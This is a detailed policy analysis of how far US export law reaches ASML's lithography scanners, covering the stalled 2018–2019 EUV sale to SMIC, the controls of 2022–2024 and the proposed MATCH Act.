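Stockpiling parts would not necessarily protect ASML. American parts remain subject to the EAR in a Dutch warehouse, and the EAR treat a change of end use within one country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can require a licence. Commerce could therefore write the rule to cover parts already in Veldhoven. Enforcing it would be harder than stopping shipments from California, but ASML has thousands of American staff and large American customers, so it would probably not want to break the rule openly.

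This would work only for parts that ASML cannot easily replace. It would let ASML keep building scanners for everyone else, unlike a complete cutoff from American parts.

### Limits on US persons

Some American controls apply to people instead of goods. In October 2022, Commerce announced that US persons need a licence for some activities that "support" the development or production of certain chips in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). US persons include citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law, even when working abroad.

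This route can affect an EUV sale only if an American person or company takes part, for example by shipping, installing or servicing the scanner. The scanner does not have to be subject to the EAR. ASML's San Diego and Wilton subsidiaries are US persons, but its Dutch parent is not.

The control does not stop Dutch employees in Veldhoven from selling a scanner that needs no American licence, if they can do it without American help. In 2023 Commerce also exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in closely allied countries, including the Netherlands. American engineers employed by ASML's Dutch company can therefore do much of the work that the 2022 rule had put in doubt. The exemption does not cover ASML's American subsidiaries, because it applies only to individuals.

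Restrictions on US persons could still make a scanner hard to maintain, especially if only a few specialists in San Diego can solve a particular problem. But they are a poor way to block the original sale, because most of ASML's staff are outside the United States.

Commerce can also issue orders against foreign companies, including denial orders, which typically bar a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR. Using one against ASML would be an extreme step, because Commerce normally issues them against companies that have broken export rules, and because it would disrupt deliveries to Intel, Samsung and TSMC as well as to China.

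### Does a Dutch licence cover the spare parts?

Suppose the Netherlands licensed an EUV scanner for export to China, and the scanner fell below every US threshold for American content. If its droplet generator needed replacing a month after ASML shipped the scanner, could Washington block the replacement?

US law would very probably cover a replacement droplet generator if it comes from San Diego. Under the de minimis rule, an American part counts as part of a foreign machine only if it is essential to the machine, customarily included in its sale and reexported with it. The original droplet generator met all these conditions, so it went to China as part of a Dutch scanner and was not itself subject to the EAR. The replacement travels separately, so it is a US-origin item in its own right and is subject to the EAR, even if it is identical to the original.

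The replacement would then need a licence if EUV scanner components need one whenever the scanner would, as seems likely. Commerce could also require one because of the buyer or the intended use. The exemption for the Netherlands would not help with a part sent straight from California, because the shipment would not come from an exempt country. The exemption might help with an American part sent from a Dutch warehouse, but Commerce could withdraw it.

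ASML might not avoid the problem by assembling the spare in Europe. A droplet generator assembled in Veldhoven with a nozzle and refill module from San Diego could count as foreign-made, so the de minimis rule would apply to it. But the American share would be based on the price of the droplet generator instead of the scanner. If the American parts were worth $600,000 and the finished unit $1 million (both illustrative), the American share would be 60 percent. The same parts would add only 0.4 percentage points to the American share of a $150 million scanner.

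This applies to every small assembly that contains valuable American parts. A scanner as a whole can be well under 25 percent American content while many of its spare parts are far over. But a new collector from Germany with no American parts would fall outside the de minimis rule, so Washington could require a licence for it only if a direct product rule covered it.

Washington can also require licences for some software on machines it has already allowed. The EAR classify a software key, a code that unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, the same way as the program itself. If Commerce introduces a licence requirement after the first sale, later keys need a licence too. A chipmaker that depended on American software with expiring keys could therefore lose the use of it.

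If Washington refused spare parts, the scanner could still leave the Netherlands. But if droplet generators still last only about a month, a Chinese buyer would have to expect that a scanner sold under a Dutch licence alone might soon stop working, unless ASML could supply the American parts from somewhere else. The same rules cover American-made parts for the DUV scanners that Chinese factories already use, although the licence requirements depend on the model, the buyer and the use.

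## How was the EUV sale to SMIC stopped in 2018–2019?

The Dutch government stopped the sale by not renewing ASML's export licence when it expired, after about a year of American lobbying. No American rule prohibited the sale. The Commerce Department had reportedly audited the machine and found too little American content to require a US licence. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and the reasons for the Dutch decision are less well established than the sequence of events.

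### The order and the licence

SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019). The press first reported the order the following month, giving a price of $120 million. By then TSMC had ordered eight of the machines, Samsung six, Intel three and the American contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries one, according to DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018). ASML does not identify its customers, but SMIC later told a Shanghai newspaper that its EUV delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage, which makes the order almost certain.

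One EUV scanner with service contracts cost about €150 million, more than SMIC's 2018 profit of $134 million, and Nikkei Asian Review doubted that SMIC could have afforded it without state backing. SMIC placed the order shortly after Washington barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from using American technology.

Two people told Alper and colleagues that the Dutch government had licensed the sale. ASML also said in 2018 that the Dutch and European authorities had cleared it to sell EUV scanners to Chinese customers, and that it would treat all customers equally.

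The Dutch licence was valid until 30 June 2019. CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018) reported that delivery was due by early 2019. The date later slipped to the end of 2019, with installation by mid-2020. Public accounts do not explain the delay. If ASML had shipped the scanner on the original schedule, the Dutch licence would still have been valid and, if the reported audit was right, ASML would not have needed an American one.

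### The Commerce Department's audit

Over the following months, American officials looked for a legal way to block the sale. Two people told Alper and colleagues that the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see whether its controlled American content exceeded the de minimis rule's 25 percent threshold. One of them said it fell short.

Everything publicly known about the result comes from that one person. Alper and colleagues do not give the audit's date or the American share. They also do not explain how Commerce valued the parts that ASML buys from its own American subsidiaries, which could have changed the result by several percentage points. At the reported prices of $120 million to $150 million, the controlled American content must have been worth no more than $30 million to $37.5 million.

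Even so, the finding is probably correct, because it fits what US officials did next. If the figure had been above 25 percent, Commerce could have told ASML that it needed an American licence and then refused to grant one. Instead, the officials who wanted to stop the sale spent months trying to persuade the Dutch. At least one of them also threatened the supply of parts, which would have been largely unnecessary if they had the legal power to block the sale and simply preferred quiet diplomacy with an ally.

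A source told Nikkei Asian Review at the time that ASML's Connecticut plant made one-fifth of the components ASML needed for its machines. This figure measures something different from the audit, though the two seem consistent. It counts components rather than their value, and it leaves out San Diego and ASML's outside American suppliers. It also includes any parts that could go to China without a licence, which don't count under the de minimis rule. The total American share of the scanner could have been above 25 percent while the controlled share was below it.

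The audit covered the finished scanner as ASML built it in 2018 or 2019. It did not weaken the US government's authority over American parts that had not yet left the United States. It also can't be used to determine the American share of the scanners ASML sells today, which have different prices and components.

### The American campaign

The lobbying began in 2018. Alper and colleagues say it began after the Dutch government had issued the licence. In *The Chip Choke Point*, De Chant (2021) cites a former senior US official who said it began almost as soon as SMIC placed its order. Both accounts may be right, since neither gives a date for the licence.

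Three people told Alper and colleagues that American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. US Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. Two other people said meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019.

Washington also asked Japan to promise that its companies would not sell next-generation lithography equipment to SMIC or any other Chinese company, according to De Chant. Japan's Canon was developing a possible competitor to EUV, and American officials apparently wanted to make sure SMIC could not turn to another supplier if the Dutch refused.

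In 2019 a senior White House official told Dutch diplomats that no good ally would let China buy an EUV machine, according to *Dutch Dilemma*, an article from CEPA, a Washington policy institute. He warned that ASML depended on American components and that Washington had the authority to restrict their export to the Netherlands. The official was Charles Kupperman, then deputy national security adviser, who later described the conversation himself. Named participants have described few other parts of the campaign.

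US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague in early June 2019 and urged Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale, according to three people who spoke to Alper and colleagues. In public, Pompeo asked allies not to do anything that would endanger "our shared security interest" but did not mention chip equipment.

ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. This step is the best documented because Alper and colleagues found it in a public Dutch foreign ministry database. ASML had already applied for a new licence, and the authorities would normally have decided within eight weeks, by late August.

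Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, while that application was pending. A former US official told Alper and colleagues that Kupperman raised the sale with the Dutch delegation and that Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. Alper and colleagues could not establish whether President Trump mentioned the sale.

*De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a Dutch book about the struggle over ASML, later gave a fuller account. Baazil and Koc, who covered the dispute for Bloomberg, do not name their sources for the meeting, but they write that they base important revelations on several sources and never on one side alone.

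According to Baazil and Koc, the two delegations talked for about an hour in the Cabinet Room, mostly about trade, jobs and investment. The mood was jovial until the Americans brought up SMIC's order. They told Rutte that the machine must not end up in China under any circumstances. They warned that if the Netherlands made the wrong choice, parts made by Cymer in San Diego would stop arriving and ASML's production of EUV scanners would stop. Rutte had heard the same message through lower-level officials, but this time it came directly from the president. He thanked the Americans, said he understood their position and promised a considered decision.

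Baazil and Koc's example of a customised laser that only Cymer makes is doubtful, because the EUV source's laser comes from Trumpf. Someone may have confused it with the lasers that Cymer makes for DUV scanners. Critical parts of the EUV source were made in San Diego, so the threat could still have been real, but it is not clear which parts the Americans meant to withhold.

Baazil and Koc also describe the classified documents that Rutte took home. According to the analysis in them, Chinese chips were several generations behind, and an EUV scanner would let China close the gap in one leap. The stated concern was military rather than economic, because the best chips could be used in weapons. The single leap was probably an exaggeration. Samsung and TSMC needed years of trial and error before they could use EUV in production, according to De Chant, and chipmakers rarely skip a generation. But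 even one scanner would have let SMIC start learning how to use EUV.

The Dutch government did not issue a new licence that summer. The problem became public on 6 November 2019, when Nikkei Asian Review reported, citing three people, that the shipment was "pending later notice". One source said that ASML had decided to hold the scanner back to avoid upsetting the US government. ASML denied that American pressure was the reason and said that it could not ship without a licence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*. ASML did need a licence, but its answer did not explain why the licence had not arrived.

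Alper and colleagues published their account of the American campaign on 6 January 2020. Within two weeks, the US ambassador to the Netherlands, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed the pressure to the newspaper Financieele Dagblad. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he said, as quoted in DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). China's ambassador, Xu Hong, had warned the same week that relations between China and the Netherlands would suffer if the Dutch gave in to Washington.

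### Why did the Dutch government not renew the licence?

If the audit's reported result is correct, US legal power over the scanner cannot explain why the sale did not go ahead. The Dutch government could have renewed the licence, and ASML could then have shipped the scanner without the US Commerce Department's approval.

Washington could have changed its rules, however, and by November 2019 the Commerce Department was discussing whether to lower the 25 percent threshold in some cases. In February 2020 the Financieele Dagblad reported on American plans to require licences for shipping chipmaking equipment with American parts to China. Dutch members of parliament asked the trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, about these plans. Kaag (2020), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, replied that the cabinet would wait for a formal American position before judging them. She added that countries were free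 to introduce export rules beyond those they had agreed on together, and that the Netherlands had no plans for a similar rule.

These plans became public months after the licence had expired, so they probably don't explain what the Dutch government did in the summer of 2019. American officials may have raised the idea privately before then, but it doesn't appear in any account of the talks. The plans could still have influenced the Dutch later, while ASML's new application was pending. Approving the scanner in early 2020 might have provoked an American rule covering much more than one machine.

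The threat to withhold parts fits the timing better. Kupperman's warning to the diplomats came in 2019, and Baazil and Koc's sources say Rutte heard a blunter version less than three weeks after the licence expired. The threat did not depend on the American share of the finished scanner, and defying it would have put ASML's whole EUV business at risk for one Chinese order.

Hoekstra denied that there had been any threat, saying that friends do not have to threaten each other, according to NL Times' *Dutch ASML-technology should not go to China, says American ambassador* (2020). An ambassador would probably say this whether or not there had been a threat, and Kupperman's own recollection is better evidence. But it is only evidence that the Americans made the threat. No Dutch participant has publicly said that the threat decided the matter, and it is not known whether Rutte believed Washington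 would carry it out.

The Dutch may also have come to share the American view of the risk. Officials were careful to describe the decision as a matter of security. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said the government weighed economic and security interests in licensing decisions, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020). But the government would have said much the same if it had been giving in to pressure, because Dutch law allows it to refuse a licence on security grounds but not because an ally asks.

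The Dutch authorities had approved a licence for the sale in 2018, and the buyer and the machine did not change over the next year. James Lewis, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the new licence if "left to their own devices". Lewis thought the Americans had persuaded them largely with security arguments. Noah Barkin, who studied relations between Europe and China at the research firm Rhodium Group, said that European governments had until then worried more about Chinese companies buying European ones than about exports. The broad American approach to export controls surprised them.

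So the security argument probably mattered, but the Netherlands does not seem to have reached it alone. The intelligence report may have contained information about Chinese buyers or weapons programmes that Dutch officials did not have in 2018. It may also have given them a respectable reason for a decision they had to make anyway. Neither the report nor the Dutch government's own assessment is public, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart.

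The sale was also easier to stop because losing it did ASML little financial harm. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in January 2020 that the missing licence would have "zero impact" on the company's finances, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), a report on the news site Optics.org. The company had sold 26 EUV scanners in 2019 and expected to ship 35 in 2020, and it could send SMIC's to another customer. The scanner's price was about 1 percent of ASML's 2019 sales of €11.8 billion. Future orders from China might have been worth billions, but ASML could still sell DUV scanners there. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2020.

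Leaving the application undecided also suited the Dutch government, because it stopped the sale, as Washington wanted, without an announcement. An outright refusal would have required a letter giving reasons, to which ASML could have objected, and would have given China a formal decision to protest against.

The evidence suggests that the sale would probably have gone ahead without American pressure. Washington combined a security argument with a threat to ASML's supply of parts, and the Dutch had little to lose by agreeing. It is uncertain how much of the effect came from the threat, but the American-made parts of the light source mattered more as a means of pressure than as a basis for legal control over the scanner.

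### Did earlier technology deals give Washington a veto?

Some commentators argue that Washington gained a right to block the sale much earlier, when it let ASML have American EUV technology. They usually cite a 1990s research consortium and ASML's purchases of two American companies.

Intel, AMD and Motorola set up the consortium, a company called EUV LLC, in 1997. It paid three US government laboratories to develop EUV lithography. ASML joined in 1999 after reaching an agreement with the US Department of Energy, which ran the laboratories. Under the terms reported at the time, ASML was to do research and manufacturing in the United States and buy some components from American suppliers. The terms were meant to bring work to American factories and laboratories, and did not cover sales to China.

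In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American maker of scanners whose factory in Wilton now builds ASML's reticle stages. The US government reviewed the deal on security grounds, partly because the company's subsidiary Tinsley made precision optics with military uses. The purchase went ahead after ASML agreed to try to sell Tinsley. This condition concerned the ownership of a sensitive business and again did not restrict where ASML could sell its scanners.

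ASML's purchase of Cymer in 2013 also needed approval from the American authorities. The best-known commitment from that deal was that Cymer would keep supplying light sources to ASML's competitors, which was a matter of competition policy. ASML has owned Cymer outright since then, so no separate American seller could object to an export.

None of these published terms gives Washington a say over exports to China. An unpublished one could exist, since the US government keeps confidential the security agreements it makes when reviewing foreign takeovers. A licence for technology from the government laboratories may also have restricted its use. But patents normally last for 20 years, so those from the 1990s had expired or were close to expiring by 2019, and a US patent does not by itself cover a machine that a company builds in the Netherlands and sells in China.

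The events of 2018 and 2019 are stronger evidence against a hidden veto. If the US had held one, its officials could have invoked it as soon as they learned of SMIC's order, and would hardly have needed to audit the scanner, hold four rounds of talks and send the secretary of state to The Hague. Neither Alper and colleagues nor Baazil and Koc, in their account of the White House meeting, mention any American official claiming such a right. The Americans talked about parts they could stop sending rather than promises ASML had made.

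The deals may still have helped Washington indirectly. They left ASML with important factories in Connecticut and California, and with suppliers it might not otherwise have used. Kupperman's threat would have been much weaker if ASML had moved all the work to Veldhoven after buying the technology.

### The American ban that did not exist

No US rule covered the sale, though many later accounts describe these events as an American ban. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), for example, refers to US rules imposed in 2019. Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, which may have caused some of the confusion, but it did not add SMIC until December 2020, almost 18 months after ASML's licence had expired. The direct product rule for chipmaking equipment came only in December 2024.

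Other descriptions come closer but are still misleading. *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, in the Dutch foreign-policy magazine Clingendael Spectator, says American officials persuaded the Netherlands to "revoke" ASML's licences. CEPA writes that the Netherlands suspended the licence. Revoking or suspending it would have meant withdrawing a permission that was still valid, but the licence expired. DutchNews (2026) wrote that EUV scanners had never been exportable to China, but the 2018 licence allowed their export while it was valid.

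In late 2019, the Dutch government could have let ASML sell China an EUV scanner by issuing a new licence, and Washington would have had to find a way to respond. Under an American ban, ASML would also have needed permission from the Commerce Department.

Dutch ministers have consistently presented the decision as their own. "Our country makes its own wise decisions," Rutte said in January 2020, according to Bits&Chips' *US confirms pressure on Dutch to block EUV scanner export*. In October 2020, Kaag told parliament that the cabinet never disclosed information about pending applications. *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Kaag, 2020) made a one-time exception because the case was important, but put the details in a confidential annex that only members of parliament could read. The letter implies that the government had still not formally decided,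 16 months after the licence expired.

ASML also described the matter as undecided. In January 2020 Wennink said he was surprised to have waited so long for a new licence. A year later the company told De Chant that the Dutch government was still processing its request and that "the decision is with the Dutch authorities". By then SMIC had begun saying publicly that it could make more advanced chips without EUV.

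Later ministers have said the same. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024) about newer controls on DUV scanners, the government called its export measures national decisions based on national security. Sjoerdsma took the same position in July 2026. This accurately describes who signs the licences, but it leaves out what Kupperman told the Dutch diplomats in 2019.

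## How has US law reached further since 2019?

US rules now cover many more of ASML's machines than they did when its licence to supply SMIC expired. The Dutch government still makes most of the decisions about exports from Veldhoven, because the US has either exempted the Netherlands or dropped its own licence requirement once the Dutch adopted one. The main change for EUV came in December 2024, when the Commerce Department brought scanners bound for China under US law and exempted the Netherlands from the licence requirement in the same rule.

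### American staff, October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its first large package of chip controls on China. The package restricted American exports of equipment for making advanced chips and extended US law to certain AI chips and supercomputer parts made abroad. ASML could still ship a Dutch-made immersion scanner to an advanced Chinese factory without an American licence if controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of it. But the package also restricted the work of US persons from 12 October, so ASML's immediate problem was its American staff. An American engineer might need a licence to install the same scanner.

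The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records many companies' objections that Washington was acting alone. They argued that foreign equipment outside US control would undercut the rules, and that foreign manufacturers would start to redesign their products to avoid American parts. One added that no ally had placed similar limits on its own citizens. Commerce did not dispute that point, and in October 2023 it eased the limits for Americans working for companies based in allied countries.

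### Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023

The foreign equipment that worried American companies came largely from the Netherlands and Japan, where the company Nikon also makes immersion scanners. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of some of their own equipment. The officials did not publish its terms, and it changed no one's legal obligations until the two allies wrote their own rules. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch rules on 1 September.

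The Dutch rule required a licence for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, so ASML now needed Dutch permission to sell them to China. The regulations define controlled equipment by its technology and performance rather than by its buyer, according to *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an English translation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Washington had obtained a restriction without having to claim that US law covered a Dutch machine.

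### The zero threshold, October 2023

The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also print advanced chips by multi-patterning. They differ from the newer models mainly in overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up one layer with another. Good overlay is especially valuable in multi-patterning.

In October 2023 Commerce divided immersion scanners into those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less and those between 1.50 and 2.40. For the second, less accurate group, it cut the de minimis threshold from 25 percent to zero, starting on 17 November, so that any controlled American content would bring a scanner under US law. ASML's scanners very probably contained some, since the company builds its DUV light sources in San Diego.

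Commerce had considered lowering the threshold in early 2020, but the version it adopted applied only to scanners meant for advanced logic chips (broadly, processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and later). A Chinese factory making older kinds of chips could normally still buy an NXT:1980i without a licence from either government.

Commerce did not apply the zero threshold if the exporting country had the scanner on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it "does not need to impose additional controls" on exports from a country with an equivalent control. This is probably why it left the threshold for the more accurate scanners at 25 percent, since the Netherlands and Japan already controlled those.

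The rule added equipment used alongside EUV scanners, including protective films for EUV masks, machines that inspect the masks and machines that coat wafers with EUV-sensitive chemicals. A Chinese chipmaker that managed to obtain an EUV scanner would therefore need American licences for much of the American equipment around it. The rule did not lower the threshold for the scanners themselves, which were already on the American list.

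### The Dutch take over the older scanners, September 2024

The Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i on 7 September 2024. It said these machines could help make chips with "advanced military applications" and that this affected Dutch security interests, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024).

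ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to export these two models, and cited the paragraph of the EAR that contains the zero threshold. *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

The rule text supports ASML's reading. Under the August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the zero threshold does not apply if the country of first export "has this commodity specified on an export control list". A footnote names Japan and the Netherlands as such countries. It dates the Dutch listing to 9 September 2024, two days after the Dutch rule took effect, but the difference no longer matters in practice.

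Until January 2025, this clause required only that the exporting country have "a commodity" on a control list, which almost any listed product would have satisfied. Read literally, it would have exempted the NXT:1980i from the start, because the Netherlands already controlled other goods, but ASML evidently did not rely on that reading. Commerce changed "a" to "this" to make clear that the clause referred to the scanner, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

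The clause depends on whether the Netherlands lists the scanner, not on how often it refuses a licence. The zero threshold would therefore still not apply if the Dutch approved a sale that Washington would have refused. Tom's Hardware doubted that they would approve one, because Washington expects its allies to match its controls.

The Dutch government regained the power to decide by adopting a control wider than the American one. In early 2023 ASML normally needed no licence to export an NXT:1980i. Under the zero threshold it needed an American licence, but only if the machine was going to China or a similar destination to make advanced logic chips. It now needs a Dutch licence for any export outside the EU, even if the buyer makes simple chips for cars.

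### The rules of December 2024

Three months later Commerce issued two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. The first covers EUV scanners and the newer immersion scanners bound for China, whoever the buyer is. The second covers most other chipmaking equipment, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i, but at first applied only to companies that Commerce had marked "footnote 5" on its Entity List. SMIC is one of these companies, according to *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, an article by the American law firm Wiggin and Dana.

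A single chip inside a machine can trigger either version, and the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to presume that any chip does. In practice, any EUV scanner that ASML sold to China would now be subject to the EAR. Before December 2024, a scanner with the American content reported in the audit would normally have been outside the regulations.

The Bureau said it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands, because they belong to international export control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment. The Dutch government therefore did not have to adopt any new controls to qualify.

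A second exemption covers exporters in any country with equivalent controls, whether or not the country is on the list. This makes the Dutch position somewhat safer than the list alone would. If Commerce removed the Netherlands from the list, ASML could argue that it needs no American licence for EUV scanners because Dutch law already requires one. It is unclear whether a country has to match the American controls only for the machine in question or for all the equipment the rule covers. Commerce could also delete both exemptions.

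The ordinary 25 percent test still applies under both exemptions, so a scanner with more than 25 percent controlled American content would probably still need an American licence.

The exemptions for the older immersion scanners have gaps. Under the second version, as Commerce issued it, ASML needs an American licence to supply an NXT:1980i to a footnote 5 company from a country outside a group of close US partners, or to transfer one to such a company within China. If ASML took back an NXT:1980i from a Chinese factory and resold it to SMIC, the resale could need an American licence. It would probably not need a new Dutch export licence, because the scanner would not leave the Netherlands a second time.

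### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Commerce extended the second version to any factory in China that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, even if its owner is not on the Entity List. It also added controls on parts, software and technology that improve the resolution or overlay of DUV scanners. These controls could stop a Chinese factory from using American upgrades to bring an older scanner's performance closer to that of newer models.

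In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List versions of the rule to companies at least 50 percent owned by companies on the list. This could affect EUV because the Huawei version covers sales of scanners. Commerce suspended the change in November 2025, until 9 November 2026. Unless it has prolonged the suspension, a Chinese chipmaker half-owned by Huawei now counts as Huawei under the rule.

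Commerce has also enforced its older rules more aggressively. It penalised the American equipment maker Applied Materials, which had moved some manufacturing to South Korea and shipped or tried to ship about $126.3 million of equipment from there to SMIC between 2020 and 2022. The company argued that its equipment was no longer American under a test borrowed from customs law, and that neither the de minimis rule nor the foreign direct product rule covered it. According to Wiggin and Dana, Commerce rejected that analysis. ASML's scanners are much more foreign than this equipment, but the case suggests that a module begun in San Diego and finished in Veldhoven could still count as American.

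The exemption for allied countries has survived so far. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, in CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the regulations, still contained the list of exempt countries in December 2025, and the August 2026 text of Part 734 still refers to exclusions from the licence requirement. The MATCH Act, which could override the exemption, was still a bill in late November 2026. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that month that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters and Bloomberg reports.

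### Does Washington step back once the Dutch act?

The history of the NXT:1970i and 1980i suggests a pattern in which Washington claims jurisdiction over a machine, the Dutch adopt their own control, and Washington then gives up its claim. For these two models, the sequence took less than ten months, from November 2023 to September 2024. The US rule had included the clause that ended the American claim from the beginning, so Washington had in effect offered the Dutch a choice between licensing the scanners themselves and letting the Americans do it.

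The other cases fit less well. The Dutch acted first on the newer immersion scanners, after diplomatic talks, and the zero threshold never applied to those scanners. The Dutch also required licences for EUV scanners long before Commerce claimed jurisdiction over them in December 2024. Commerce waived its licence requirement for exports from the Netherlands but kept its claim, so an EUV scanner bound for China is still subject to the EAR. Commerce also relaxed its limits on American staff, although the allies had no similar limits.

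The table shows how each measure affects exports from the Netherlands to China.

| Measure | EUV scanners | NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-person limits, October 2022 | Can restrict American staff | Can restrict American staff | Can restrict American staff |
| Dutch rule, September 2023 | No change, Dutch licence already needed | Dutch licence | Not covered |
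| US zero threshold, November 2023 | Not covered | Not covered | US licence if for advanced logic chips |
| Dutch rule, September 2024 | No change | No change | Dutch licence replaces the US one |
| First US rule, December 2024 | Covered, but the Netherlands is exempt | Covered, but the Netherlands is exempt | Not covered |
| Second US rule, December 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for some buyers, but direct exports from the Netherlands are exempt |

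An EUV export from Veldhoven to China needs a Dutch licence today. For most buyers, it would not need an American one if the controlled American content is 25 percent or less and no American staff provide restricted help.

It is less clear whether sales to SMIC or Huawei would need a US licence. SMIC's footnote 5 status does not add a licence requirement for EUV scanners, because the footnote 5 rule excludes them. But SMIC is on the Entity List, and Commerce could argue that the scanner needs a licence for that reason now that it is subject to the EAR. The Huawei version of the rule could also apply if SMIC wanted the scanner to make Huawei's chips. In those cases ASML might need permission from both the US and Dutch governments, and either could stop the sale.

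### The dispute over servicing

None of these rules fully controls the maintenance of immersion scanners already in China. Chipmaking equipment can quickly become too inaccurate for production without regular servicing, so the US government wanted ASML to do less servicing there. US rules cover American engineers and American spare parts, but not a Dutch engineer who adjusts a scanner in China or fits a part with no American connection.

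The Biden administration reached a handshake agreement with the Dutch government to close this gap by limiting maintenance in China, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. This account comes from two unnamed senior Biden officials quoted in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). The Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

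Neither the terms of the agreement nor the Dutch government's reasons for backing out are public. The government may have wanted to see what the new US administration would ask for before giving anything to the old one. The agreement had not become a Dutch rule, so the government could abandon it without changing any law.

The Trump administration soon took up the issue again. By February 2025 its officials had met their Dutch and Japanese counterparts to discuss stopping engineers at ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, from maintaining equipment in China. The American officials wanted the allies to match the limits that already applied to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American companies, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

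### Security or economics?

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors in September 2024 that the restrictions had become more economically motivated and were getting harder to justify on national security grounds.

Commerce had already answered this kind of criticism in its rules. In 2023 its Bureau of Industry and Security said it had taken "a scalpel approach", using the narrowest restrictions that would slow China's military modernisation. It argued that the Chinese government deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work and can demand help from companies, so sales to a civilian chipmaker can benefit the armed forces. In December 2024 it added that advanced chips help train AI models that could be used in weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

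The design of the early rules supports Commerce. They exempted Chinese factories that make older chips, which would have been a strange choice if the aim had been to protect American chipmakers from competition, since those factories compete with foreign ones too. The rules also cost American equipment makers sales in China before they cost ASML any.

Fouquet's argument is stronger for the later pressure on allies. When only American companies have to stop servicing Chinese factories, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep business that their American rivals lose. Making the allies follow the same rules would close a gap in the controls, but also remove the American companies' disadvantage. Commerce does not fully separate the two aims. Its December 2024 rule lists damage to American and allied "technology leadership" among the effects of China's drive for its own chip industry.

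ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would backfire by speeding up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), another Global Times article relaying Reuters. ASML has a large stake in this argument because it expected about 20 percent of its sales in 2026 to come from China.

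Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in December 2024 that China had responded to the controls by funding research and supporting its own equipment makers, but cited this as a reason for further restrictions. It noted that China had been seeking a self-sufficient chip industry for decades. If China would have built its own machines anyway, selling it fewer foreign ones slows it down in the meantime. Dassen's objection holds only if the restrictions speed up China's development of its own machines enough to outweigh that delay. Neither ASML nor Commerce has published an estimate of either effect.

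## Could Washington cut off the American parts, and at what cost?

The Commerce Department could stop shipments of American parts to ASML's factory in Veldhoven within days. A complete cut-off would halt production of new EUV scanners and, if it lasted, reduce the supply of AI chips to American companies. Keeping American parts out of machines bound for China would do the United States far less harm. The MATCH Act, a bill still before Congress in early December 2026, would let Washington do that if the Netherlands did not tighten its own export controls.

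### What the MATCH Act would do

Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill, H.R. 8170, in the House on 2 April 2026, with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader. The list must include every immersion scanner and anything that already needs an American licence for China, so it covers EUV.

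The departments would then press allied governments to stop licensing this equipment for China. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or name those that had not. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. After that, the United States would have to impose its own controls on equipment from the countries it had named.

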